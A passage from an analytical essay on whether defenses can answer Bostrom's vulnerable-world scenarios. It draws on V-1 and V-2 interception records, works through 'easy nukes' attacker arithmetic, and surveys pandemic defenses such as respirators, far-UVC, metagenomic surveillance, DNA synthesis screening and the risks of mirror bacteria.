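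For the first six days the results were worse than before the move, with 204 of 473 bombs reaching London, but they then improved quickly. The percentages below are shares of the bombs the defenders detected, calculated from Hill's totals.

| Period | Bombs detected | Fighters destroyed | Guns destroyed | All defenses destroyed | Reached London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June–15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 32% | 9% | 42% | 43% |
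| 16 July–5 September 1944 | 3,791 | 22% | 32% | 59% | 28% |
| 16 September 1944–14 January 1945 | 638 | 11% | 52% | 63% | 11% |
| 3–29 March 1945 | 125 | 3% | 70% | 73% | 10% |

Balloons account for most of the remaining successes. The defenses had their best day of the summer on 28 August, when 97 bombs approached and four reached London. Hill reported that the defenses brought down 90 of them, while Sandys, in another report in Papers Past, claimed 97 of 101 launched. Sandys also credited the balloons with 500 bombs over the campaign, but the authorities confirmed only 232 after checking the claims. Discrepancies like these are a reason to treat early success rates for any new defense with some suspicion.

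Interception also explains only part of the fall in the share of bombs reaching London, from 43 to about 10 percent. HyperWar's *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, another table from the official history, separates the bombs that got past the defenses from those that hit London. In the first period, three quarters of the bombs that got past reached the city. In the autumn only 28 percent did, because the Germans had lost their French bases and were launching less accurately from aircraft. They launched 10,492 bombs in all, of which 2,419 reached London.

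A bomb that the defenders shot down could still kill people where it fell. The Evening Post's *Effectiveness Decreased* (1944) quotes an official's estimate that ten bombs killed one civilian in the counties south of London but would have killed 22 in the city. The defense therefore saved many lives in London but led to a smaller number of deaths elsewhere. It also had gaps. On Christmas Eve 1944, German aircraft launched V-1s toward Manchester over a stretch of coast where Hill had no guns. Thirty crossed the coast and killed 37 people. Hill thought that a series of such attacks from new directions would have had some success, and he could not guard the whole coast.

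### The V-2

Germany's other long-range weapon, the V-2 rocket, first hit London on 8 September 1944. It flew there from Holland in under five minutes, many times faster than any bomber, so no fighter could catch it. Crews needed little more than a portable stand on a slab of concrete to fire it, and British analysts examined nearly 100,000 photographs of western Holland without finding a single firing point.

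General Frederick Pile, who commanded the anti-aircraft guns, proposed filling the rocket's path with shell fragments. When he asked for a trial in December 1944, one scientist put the chance of success at 1 percent per attempt and another at 0.1 percent. In March 1945 a panel estimated that 400 rounds would have at best a one in thirty chance of hitting a given rocket. The Chiefs of Staff rejected the plan on 30 March, three days after the last rocket had landed.

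The Germans fired at least 1,300 V-2s at London, and 518 of them, about 40 percent, came down in the city. For the V-1, the share was 23 percent overall and about 5 percent from September 1944 onward. The rockets killed 2,724 people in Britain. Hill attributes the limited toll mainly to poor accuracy and to Germany's decision to divide its fire between London and Antwerp. Each V-2 took about twenty times as much effort to build as a V-1 and carried a similar weight of explosive. Fighter-bombers attacked storage sites and railways but never stopped the firing for long. The attacks ended as Allied armies closed in on the German position in Holland.

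Hill argued that a heavier rocket attack would have been easier to counter, because the Germans would have had to store rockets in bulk, where bombers could have hit them. Nobody tested this. If he was right, attackers who fire a few weapons at a time from improvised positions are the hardest to stop at the source, which would make it harder to defend against small groups.

### What the defenders needed

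A captured specimen was decisive against the magnetic mine but helped much less against the V-2. Parts of a test rocket that came down in Sweden in June 1944 reached British analysts, and by late August they knew its size, range and approximate warhead weight, but this knowledge gave them no way to hit it. Germany held back its pressure mines until the Normandy landings in 1944, partly because it feared the Allies would recover one and copy it.

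Defenders needed time in every case, and the shortest delays understate how much. The British mastered the V-1 about eleven weeks after the first one landed, but engineers had been working on gun-laying radar since the 1930s and on proximity fuzes since about 1940. The defenders also learned by being attacked. Hill's plan assumed the wrong altitude until the bombs arrived, and the early raids gave his crews practice against a target that flew straight.

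All of these attackers were states with factories, bases and a limited supply of trained crews. Britain could bomb their launching sites, break their codes and eventually help to occupy their territory. The Allied armies did more than any gun to end the V-1 and V-2 attacks. Because each weapon came from one program, a countermeasure that worked against one copy usually worked against the rest until the enemy changed the design. Defenders would have none of these advantages against a technology that thousands of unconnected people could build in their own ways.

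The defenders were also large industrial states. By mid-August 1944 Hill had 800 heavy guns, 1,100 40 mm guns and hundreds of smaller weapons in action against the V-1, and much of his best equipment came from the United States. The gas mask comes closest to the decentralized protection that d/acc supporters favor, since it protects whoever wears it and needs no control room. But governments still had to design masks, make them by the million and train soldiers to put them on in time.

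Above all, the defenders could absorb losses while they learned. Even poison gas, the deadliest of these weapons apart from the submarine and the bomber, killed thousands of times fewer people than would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Stopping half of the V-1s was valuable because each one that got through destroyed only a few houses. On 28 August, the defenders' best day of the campaign, four V-1s reached London. If those four had carried atomic warheads, they would have left much of the city in ruins.

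### Failures in the same period

People remember the cases above partly because the defense worked, but defenses also failed in the same decades. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost in the war. Japan did not use convoys widely until late 1943, and it lacked the escorts, radar and codebreaking that had helped the Allies. The American submarines were much like the German ones that failed in the Atlantic, which suggests that the outcome depended on the defender at least as much as on the technology.

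Allied bombers also kept reaching Germany and Japan. A single raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people. In August the Japanese did not try to intercept the three aircraft that approached Hiroshima, because such small formations had usually been on reconnaissance or weather flights. Radar and fighters had worked for Britain in 1940, but they were of little use against a raid that the defenders did not recognize as an attack.

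Adding such cases would lower the apparent success rate of defense, but that rate would still not measure the chance of stopping a black ball. Before August 1945 no weapon could destroy a city with a single successful use, and a civilization that failed against a true black ball might leave no one to record it. Defenders in the historical record could often fail repeatedly and recover, and there are no cases in which the first failure would have been fatal.

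British radar is the most useful precedent for that harder problem, because the government built the system before the main attack came. Baldwin feared a weapon that already existed, planners could guess the direction it would come from, and officials had about five years between the first radar experiment and the Battle of Britain. They could also test the system in exercises with their own aircraft. Even so, it was ready only for daylight raids when the bombing began.

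## Why would no defense answer "easy nukes"?

The defenders of London faced weapons from a single enemy, knew roughly where they would come from and could survive their early mistakes. Bostrom's best-known counterfactual removes all of these advantages. It begins with real events on 12 September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which both reactors and bombs depend on. In reality a bomb also requires material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

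### From secrecy to collapse

Szilard would first try to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists were bound to have the same idea. Few would agree to stop publishing without knowing why, and telling them would spread the knowledge he wanted to contain. Before long, any inventive science student could work out the method.

Szilard then turns to Albert Einstein, as he did in reality, and together they persuade President Roosevelt to act. Their real letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. In the counterfactual, the government instead bans nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories and closes the university physics departments, but officials cannot explain the ban without giving away the secret. Dismissed students and professors try to guess what the danger is, and some guess correctly. A few of them tell colleagues to impress them, and an opponent of the ban might publish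 the method to show that the ban is useless. Even if nothing leaks in the United States, scientists elsewhere make the same discovery.

The government could also restrict the materials, though hardly anyone would accept this until bombs had destroyed a few cities. Nobody could eliminate metal, so the authorities would ban glassmaking and confiscate windowpanes, batteries and magnets. But pieces of glass would still lie everywhere, and some people would have hidden batteries. Attackers would keep destroying cities out of nihilism, greed, revenge or curiosity, and the survivors would leave for the countryside. Police would raid homes, pay informers and perhaps execute on the spot anyone who kept the banned materials.

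Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. Even so, it seems to meet his definition of devastation, since a world without electricity or glass would almost certainly lose more than half of its output for over a decade. In the pessimistic version, governments lose control and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too poor for anyone to build a bomb. Survivors would remember the method, so the danger would return as soon as people relearned how to make sheet glass and generators.

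### Counting the attackers

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He also expects news of the first attack to spread everywhere and lead people who would otherwise never have thought of the idea to consider it.

If each of the 8,000 makes one attempt and each success kills a million people, devastation (about 1.2 billion deaths) takes 1,200 successes.

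| Share of attempts stopped | Successful attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,200 | 1.2 billion |
| 99% | 80 | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 | 8 million |

A defense that stops 85 percent of the attempts leaves the world exactly at the threshold of civilizational devastation. If it stops 99 percent, the death toll is roughly that of the Second World War, and if it stops 99.9 percent, eight cities are still destroyed. On their best day against the V-1, the British shot down about 93 percent of the bombs. At that rate, about 560 attempts would succeed.

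A million deaths per attack is probably too high for the first row. Only about 600 cities have more than a million inhabitants, so many of the 1,200 bombs would have to fall on smaller places or on cities already in ruins. But far fewer bombs would reach the economic threshold in Bostrom's definition. The 300 largest metropolitan areas produce nearly half of the world's output, and losing them all would presumably drag down much of the rest. To keep successful attacks below 300, a defense would have to stop more than 96 percent of attempts.

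About 130 million people reach adulthood each year, so at one in a million, the residual would also gain 130 new attackers annually. After the first wave, a defense that stopped 99 percent of attacks would still lose about one city a year.

One in a million is a guess, but the argument does not depend much on it. With no defense, one willing person in 6.7 million would be enough for 1,200 successes. But if the figure were one in 100 million, there would be 80 attackers, and the world could lose 80 cities and still be below the threshold for deaths.

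### Testing the defenses

**Secrecy** fails if anyone who knows or can work out the method reveals it. If each of 100 people has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent, and with 500 people it is over 99 percent. Bostrom and two colleagues describe a related problem, the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a step alone, such as publishing a dangerous result, someone will probably misjudge and take it even if most of them think it unwise. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish material about the hydrogen bomb even though the Department of Energy went to court to stop it. Silence can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about what that probably meant.

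Secrecy could still delay the spread of easy nukes. The real Szilard persuaded some physicists to hold back their papers, although others wanted the credit or believed that science should be open. Spies helped the Soviet Union test a bomb four years after the United States, and Bostrom cites an estimate that it would have needed only another year or two without them. Such a delay is valuable if a defense is on its way, but in the counterfactual none is.

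**Control of materials** works when the dangerous ingredient is rare and few people need it. Glass, metal and batteries are in almost every home. A government would have to find nearly all of them, because an attacker would need only one of each.

**Detection** would be difficult because the materials are so common. Border monitors search for radioactive material, but a scanner looking for glass, metal and batteries would flag almost every suitcase. Screening people would also be difficult because attackers are so rare. Suppose a test identified 99 percent of them and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand. Applied to the whole world, it would flag about 7,900 attackers and eight million innocent people, or roughly a thousand innocents for each attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent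 people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-positive rate ten times lower.

**Interception** depends on a gap between launch and impact, but these bombs don't have to travel. Someone could build one in an apartment in the city they intend to destroy. Guns or checkpoints around the city wouldn't stop an attack from inside it, and the explosion would be the first sign of it.

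**Shelters** have the same problem, because people need a warning to reach them in time. Unless everyone lived underground, shelters would mainly save people on the outskirts and protect survivors from fallout. If they halved the deaths from each bomb, the number of successful attacks needed to reach the threshold for deaths would rise to 2,400, but the cities would suffer the same destruction.

**Emptying the cities** looks much better for saving lives. If everyone lived in settlements of at most 10,000 people, the blasts would kill no more than 80 million even if all 8,000 attackers succeeded, the same toll as in the 99 percent row of the table. But cities produce most of the world's output, and a hurried evacuation would leave billions of people without proper housing, water or work. Dispersal would therefore probably avoid the deaths in Bostrom's definition but cause the economic loss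 in it.

**The threat of punishment** would stop some attackers, particularly extortionists who hope to live and spend the money. It would do little to deter people who want to die or are delusional. An explosion would also destroy much of the evidence about who caused it. If the threat deterred nine attackers in ten, which seems optimistic, 800 would remain.

These measures could be combined. Suppose punishment deterred 90 percent of the attackers and ordinary police work caught half of the rest. That would leave 400 successes, and with most people living outside the large cities, deaths might stay far below 15 percent of humanity. Such measures could conceivably keep most people alive, but none would let people go on living in cities and using electricity much as they do now, as a defense normally would. Bostrom's own answer is preventive policing.

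### When difficulty is enough

In the milder case that Bostrom calls "moderately easy nukes", five people need a year to build one small bomb. Even if all 8,000 members of the residual found each other, they would form only 1,600 teams and build 1,600 bombs a year. If every bomb worked and killed 50,000 people, the teams would kill 80 million people a year and need 15 years without interference to kill 1.2 billion.

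They would not have those years, because governments would react long before the fifteenth, and people would learn from each attack where to look. Each team would also need recruits, money and a workshop, and any member could reveal the plot. The larger danger would come from an organization that already had loyal members and money. Bostrom mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al-Qaeda as it was in 2001.

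In Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom", where the same team makes a pathogen instead, one success is enough for catastrophe. If the authorities had a 99 percent chance of stopping each of 1,600 such teams, their chance of stopping them all would be about one in ten million. At the same rate, 1,600 teams making bombs would succeed about 16 times and kill 800,000 people. With only 20 pathogen teams, the chance of stopping them all would be about 82 percent, and more teams would form the next year. He expects that civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

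### What has protected the real world

Nuclear weapons have in fact been closer to a "very hard nukes" scenario. A bomb requires fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a fast chain reaction, and producing it takes large, expensive plants. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and lack of knowledge no longer stops everyone else from having them. According to *Radiological and Nuclear Security in A Global Context* (2010), the technical knowledge is available in the open literature, and the main safeguard is to keep people away from the material. The paper also warns that terrorist organizations have tried to obtain fissile material and that trafficking remains a significant problem.

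Nuclear weapons are expensive because their fissile material is hard to produce, not because of the energy in the explosion. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that one kiloton of explosive energy is equivalent to about $50,000 of electricity at wholesale prices. The United States has built large bombs for even less, about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, after spending more than $20 billion on the Manhattan Project. The difficulty of producing the material protects the world, though nobody designed it as a defense.

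That difficulty gives governments a limited number of plants to control, and inspectors can visit them and account for what they produce. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen argues that high capital costs and scarce material make it plausible to enforce limits on nuclear weapons. He contrasts this with AI, where ideas spread and the cost of computing falls. The nuclear bottleneck could weaken too, for instance if laser enrichment advances. Bostrom wants to discourage that work and thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment somehow became harder.

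### How rare are the people who would do it?

The 8,000 attackers are the part of the argument with the least direct evidence. Bostrom says their existence "almost follows from the law of large numbers", provided that a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to destroy a city. The claim depends on the size of that chance, and the record of terrorism can support either a higher or a lower estimate.

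After Aum's attack, several senior American figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back on those predictions about 25 years later, when no attack on the scale they feared had happened. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek describes the cult's program as the most extensive by any non-state group so far discovered, and one of only two known non-state attempts to make and spread aerosolized biological weapons or anthrax. The other was the 2001 anthrax mailings in the United States.

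Two attempts in a world of billions are weak evidence that such people are very rare, because the number of people who try something difficult is a poor measure of how many would do it if it were easy. Aum had money, trained scientists and a willingness to kill, and its biological program still failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with insiders to describe the difficulties the cult met. Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade its members. Less patient people would never have started, so they do not appear in the record. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* points out that analysts have very few cases to work with.

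Airline pilots provide a rough check on Bostrom's figure, because they can kill a large number of people at any time without much preparation. At least three times since 1990, in Morocco, Namibia and France, investigators have concluded that a pilot deliberately crashed an airliner with passengers aboard. If around half a million people have flown airliners in that period, which is only a guess, the rate is about one in 170,000, or six times Bostrom's figure. Employers screen pilots, so the rate among people in general might be higher, but someone willing to kill himself and a hundred strangers might still refuse to kill a million. The comparison makes Bostrom's figure hard to dismiss as far too high, though it doesn't establish that the figure is right.

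The economist Robin Hanson raises a different doubt in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He has yet to see any data series showing that small groups and individuals are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, poison, germs or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, one of the researchers Bostrom thanks in his paper, who found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors and says the most lethal weapons need large support teams.

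This is good evidence against the idea that the world has been sliding toward easy nukes. It is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, since the trend would have looked just as flat the day before Szilard's counterfactual walk. Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", and that policy built around unlikely extremes may go wrong. That worry applies more to the remedies than to the thought experiment.

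### If one ingredient were scarce

A bomb easier to make than the real one but harder than Bostrom's could be dangerous without ending civilization. Suppose that in 1950 people had discovered how to make a bomb from unenriched uranium. Governments could no longer rely on the difficulty of enrichment, but they could seize the uranium mines, ban nuclear power and search ships. Uranium is widely distributed, so any determined state could probably get some, but small groups would do so only occasionally.

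The strongest states would have good reason to police the rest. In 1950, Britain and France still ruled much of Africa, and they might have kept their colonies to control the mines. The United States might have done something similar in Latin America, and the Soviet Union in its own sphere. Poor states with a bomb or two would have few long-range aircraft or missiles, so their best option would be to smuggle a bomb into a port, which would also hide who had sent it. The great powers would respond by trading less and distrusting foreign ships. There would be fewer wars, but some, especially civil wars, would include nuclear explosions.

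If that meant one destroyed city a year for fifty years, with a million dead each time, 50 million people would die. That toll would be terrible, but well short of 1.2 billion. Much would depend on whether Washington and Moscow cooperated. If either armed rebels in the other's sphere, explosions would become more frequent, and a general nuclear war between the two could still cross the threshold. The world would also be harsher, and small countries would have much less independence. It would have partly left the semi-anarchic default condition, without a world government or total surveillance.

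This escape is possible only because uranium comes from mines that an army can occupy. In Bostrom's version, the bomb can be made with glass, so a great power would have to police every house with a window, including those of its own citizens.

### Recipes for ruin

People have been combining glass, metal and batteries in workshops and electric lamps for well over a century, so nobody needs to fear that combination. The same reasoning might suggest that no easy method of mass destruction exists, because someone would have stumbled on it and humanity would be gone. Nielsen accepts that this argument has some force against methods that chance would find. But billions of years of random events on Earth have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, and someone who understands the science can search in the right place.

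Nielsen worries about what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a simple and easily executed method of immense destruction that is almost impossible to govern. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make their own extinction nearly inevitable, even under the default condition. He thinks most scientists and engineers assume a friendly world without having argued for it.

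To show how a recipe could stay hidden, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each thinly coated with inert oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen. Anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the sands. The inhabitants would be safe only as long as they did not understand chemistry.

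Nielsen says he has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The story also has a gap, because a meteorite or lightning strike might have set off the fire long before anyone evolved to study it, unless natural events never supplied the spark and the oxygen together. Even without that gap, the example shows only that a recipe for ruin is conceivable under known physics, and Nielsen gives no estimate of how likely one is on Earth. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he attributes the danger of artificial superintelligence to the raw power it would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, which would matter most if such recipes exist.

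He also came to reject his earlier view that physics and a civilization's level of technology settle whether recipes for ruin exist, because the answer also depends on circumstances. Fire is much less dangerous in a town with fire-resistant walls, firefighters and building codes, and whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. Defenders can sometimes change those circumstances in advance, but against easy nukes the only such change that would save many lives is to have no large cities.

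## Can a self-spreading biological weapon be defended against?

An engineered pandemic is the real danger most often proposed as a Type-1 vulnerability. A pathogen copies itself, so a single release could harm people all over the world, and its makers need nothing as scarce as enriched uranium. But unlike an explosion, which does its damage at once, a release becomes a pandemic only if infected people keep infecting others. If defenders can keep the average number of new infections per case below one, the outbreak shrinks and dies out.

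### Who could start a pandemic?

The biologist Kevin Esvelt, in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates had the laboratory skill to produce a virus from published information, but nobody had credibly identified a virus that would cause a new pandemic. He expected this to change within a decade if scientists kept searching for such viruses and publishing what they found. He wants governments to stop funding the search.

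Bostrom's guess that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual implies 0.03 attackers among 30,000 people, so probably none. If better tools gave the same ability to ten million people, it would imply ten. But skilled people are not a random sample. Esvelt expects some people who want mass death to seek the training, and a trained virologist did join Aum Shinrikyo. He calls such people zealots and thinks only convincing evidence that every attack open to them would fail will deter them, which would make a good enough defense a deterrent as well.

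Powerful states have less use for a weapon they cannot aim. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead to new state weapons programs, according to a summary by CGSR (2026), a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. But the Soviet Union ran a very large program, so strategic logic is only partly reassuring. The main worry is a few individuals rather than rival governments, so the danger belongs under Type-1.

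### Bringing the reproduction number below one

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An airborne pathogen with R = 5 would be more contagious than the first strain of the Covid-19 virus but much less contagious than measles. To make an outbreak shrink, defenders would have to block more than 80 percent of transmission.

Filters and germicidal lamps remove the pathogen from the air. If ventilation, settling and natural decay already clear a room as fast as two air changes an hour would, and treatment adds the equivalent of eight more, removal becomes five times faster and the concentration in well-mixed air falls by 80 percent.

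Respirators act twice, because one person's mask filters the breath going out and the other person's filters the air coming in. Suppose that in everyday use a respirator lets through a tenth of the particles in each direction. A wearer is then a tenth as likely to catch the pathogen and, once infected, passes on a tenth as much, so wearers add only a hundredth as much to the spread as the same number of people without masks. If a share *a* of contact takes place in treated air, and a share *c* of people wear respirators and mix at random with everyone else, then

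R = 5 × (1 − 0.8a) × (1 − 0.99c).

The third column of the table gives the share of people who must wear respirators to bring this R below 1. But people take off their masks to eat and sleep, so the last column uses a harsher assumption, that one case in a three-person household always infects the other two. Household members either all wear respirators when they go out or none of them do. Without protection, each infected person would also infect 3.5 people outside the home, so one infected household would infect 10.5 other households. Protection outside the home has to bring that number below 1.

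| Contact in treated air | R without respirators | Wearers needed, all contact protected | Wearers needed, homes unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 81% | 91% |
| Half | 3 | 67% | 85% |
| All | 1 | just above 0% | 53% |

Neither measure has to be perfect, and each reduces how much is needed of the other. Many reusable respirators release exhaled breath through an unfiltered valve. If masks filtered only incoming air, the coverage needed in the first row would rise from 81 to 89 percent, and with homes unprotected, even universal wearing would fall just short. With a pathogen as contagious as measles (R = 15), respirators that filter in both directions would need 94 percent coverage. The required coverage would also rise if people who refuse masks spent most of their time with each other.

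How far the reproduction number R falls below 1 also matters. Each existing case leads on average to R / (1 − R) later ones, which is nine at R = 0.9 and only one at R = 0.5. An attacker who infected 10,000 people in several airports at once would cause about 20,000 cases in all at R = 0.5. Damage would then add up from attack to attack, and a single success would no longer be enough for catastrophe.

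Lowering R gains defenders time even if it stays above 1. Suppose 10,000 people are infected when the authorities react, and each round of infection takes five days. At R = 5, the pathogen would spread through the whole world in about six weeks. At R = 1.2, a little over two million people would have caught it after 100 days, and most of humanity would still be uninfected and waiting for a vaccine.

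### Respirators

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a biosecurity grantmaker, builds a plan on such physical barriers in *The Four Pillars* (2025). His pillars are protective equipment, buildings hardened against pathogens, early warning, and medical countermeasures developed after an attack. He compares masks by protection factor, the number by which a mask divides the particles its wearer inhales.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit |
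|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | under 10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
| Elastomeric respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–80 |
| Powered air-purifying respirator | about 10,000 | $600–2,500 |
| Hazmat suit with its own air supply | about 1 million | $2,000–10,000 |

Snyder-Beattie favors the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone facepiece with replaceable filters. It can be stored for more than ten years, and one set of filters can last six months. When two people each wear one that filters both inhaled and exhaled air, their protection factors multiply, so two factors of 100 give 10,000. He thinks this might stop any pathogen that passes between people through the air.

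Under the plan, the people who run power plants, waterworks and hospitals would wear masks and everyone else would stay at home, so 81 percent of the population would not need to wear them. Studies estimate that the United States has between 12 and 45 million such workers. Esvelt similarly estimates that food, water, energy and policing employ 4.6 percent of Americans, and that adding healthcare and critical manufacturing brings the share to just over 10 percent.

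Snyder-Beattie thinks the United States could stockpile 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. That budget requires a price under $17 each, which is below the range in his own table, but he reports that some foreign manufacturers already claim to make them for less than $5. At $17, respirators for a tenth of humanity would cost about $14 billion, around half a percent of what the world's governments spend on their armed forces in a year. Critical workers would also need the equipment within 24 hours, which may be harder than paying for it.

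Esvelt would rather give workers powered respirators, which pump filtered air to the face. He calculates that a person who shares a small room with a measles patient might encounter 10,000 infectious units, and that a powered respirator in perfect condition would let through between one and six of them. An elastomeric respirator with a protection factor of 100 would let through about 100 unless the patient wore one too. The cheaper mask therefore depends on both people wearing it, and sick people, small children and people who don't know they are infected can't be relied on to do so. Esvelt wants equipment that is comfortable enough for long shifts and safe for an untrained person, but it did not yet exist in 2022.

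### Light that cleans the air

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of roughly 200 to 230 nanometers. It kills microbes in air and on surfaces, but the dead outer layer of the skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb it before it reaches living cells. Esvelt reports that a dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimeter destroys about 90 percent of pathogens.

The protection far-UVC can provide therefore depends on how much of it regulators let people receive. In 2022 an American association of industrial hygienists recommended a daily limit of 478 millijoules per square centimeter of skin, while the international commission on non-ionizing radiation kept its limit at 23. If the air in a room received the same dose as the people in it, spread over eight hours, the higher limit would permit the equivalent of roughly 70 to 140 air changes an hour, and the lower one only 3 to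 7. Combined with the two air changes an hour in the earlier example, far-UVC at the lower limit would cut airborne pathogens by 62 to 77 percent, short of the 80 percent used for the table.

Even at the higher limit, far-UVC would not protect two people in conversation, because a pathogen can cross the gap between them in about a second. Esvelt calculates that a lamp strong enough to prevent this would deliver 28,800 millijoules in eight hours, sixty times the higher limit. He suggests lamps that switch on only when someone speaks or coughs. Nobody has shown that such doses are safe over the long term, and as of 2022, nobody had tested how much far-UVC reduces infections in ordinary buildings.

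The lamps available then cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters, or $1,000 to $2,000 per worker if ten people worked in that space. Esvelt puts the yearly loss from ordinary infectious disease at about $2,000 per American worker, so employers would break even only if the lamps prevented at least half of that loss, and workers also catch infections at home. LED lamps could be far cheaper, but their efficiency first had to improve about fiftyfold. If the lamps ever pay for themselves, buildings would have them before an attack, even if no government predicted one.

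### Fast and stealthy pandemics

In a 2023 talk, *Screening all DNA synthesis and reliably detecting stealth pandemics*, Esvelt contrasted two kinds of attack he called "Wildfire" and "Stealth". A wildfire pandemic spreads so fast and kills so many that essential workers may stop going to work, causing food, water and power supplies to fail. A stealth pandemic spreads for months or years without causing obvious illness, as HIV did before doctors recognized it, and does its harm after most people have caught it.

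Vaccines are too slow to contain a fast-spreading pandemic on their own. Researchers can design a vaccine within a day of reading a pathogen's genome, but testing, manufacture and distribution take much longer. Governments have set a target of 100 days. Within 100 days of its sequencing in November 2021, the omicron variant had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe, even without a deliberate release in several airports at once. Esvelt adds that a capable attacker might design an agent to resist known vaccines and drugs. He supports faster vaccine production but does not rely on it. Vaccines can still end a pandemic that barriers have slowed, so the two defenses work better together.

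The authorities cannot respond to a stealth pandemic until they know about it. Metagenomic sequencing could detect one because it reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for particular diseases. A laboratory that sequenced airport wastewater every day could look for any fragment that was becoming exponentially more common, even if no doctor had seen a patient. Esvelt estimated that monitoring all 328 American ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year, and a basic network at the world's air hubs perhaps tens of millions. Governments have started to work on early warning more generally. Britain has developed a "Biothreats Radar" to improve its disease monitoring, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*.

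Snyder-Beattie wants to detect any new pathogen before 0.1 percent of humanity, or eight million people, has caught it. If infections double every three days, nearly everyone would be infected ten doublings later, or in about a month. Only 22 days would remain before 15 percent of humanity was infected, which is enough to meet Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent dead if every infection is fatal. A system ten times as sensitive would gain ten days. It would gain over three months against a stealthy agent that doubled every month, so greater sensitivity helps most against stealthy attacks.

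Sequencing can reveal that something is spreading, but people still have to judge whether it is dangerous. In a wildfire pandemic, the deaths would make that obvious. In a stealth pandemic, officials would have to ask healthy people to wear masks because a genetic sequence was becoming more common in sewage, and most such sequences would turn out to be harmless. Cleaner indoor air is especially valuable in this case because it protects people even if they don't believe the warning.

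### Reducing the number of attempts

Esvelt's first step, delay, is meant to keep the number of capable attackers low until the defenses are ready. One measure is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which means the manufacturer checks the customer and compares the requested sequence with those of known hazards. In 2022 members of an industry group did this voluntarily and at their own expense, while other suppliers had no general duty to screen. Esvelt wants governments to require screening for every order and later for every machine that can make DNA. He estimates that secure, universal screening could cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold.

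If he is right, screening would help about as much as a hundredfold improvement in defenses that act after a release. But screening can detect only what its operators know to look for, and attackers could learn what to look for from a public list of the worst sequences. Esvelt therefore wants scientists who find a new hazard to report it privately to the people who run the screening.

Governments can also stop funding the riskiest research. On 28 July 2026 the United States announced that it would no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading immunity. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the policy applies in principle to any biological agent rather than to a fixed list. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*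 (2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favored stricter oversight but fears that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, expects it to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects the government had already suspended concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A chilling effect would also hinder defenders, who need some of the same research. Such rules would cover privately funded laboratories only if Congress passed a law.

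### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things make proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and use right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium.

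*Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* by Adamala and colleagues in December 2024, warns that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The bacteria could also persist in the environment because the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack them. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the 38 scientists included two Nobel laureates and released a 299-page technical report with the article. Some of them had once hoped to create mirror organisms themselves. They thought the ability to do so was at least a decade away and would require large investments, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

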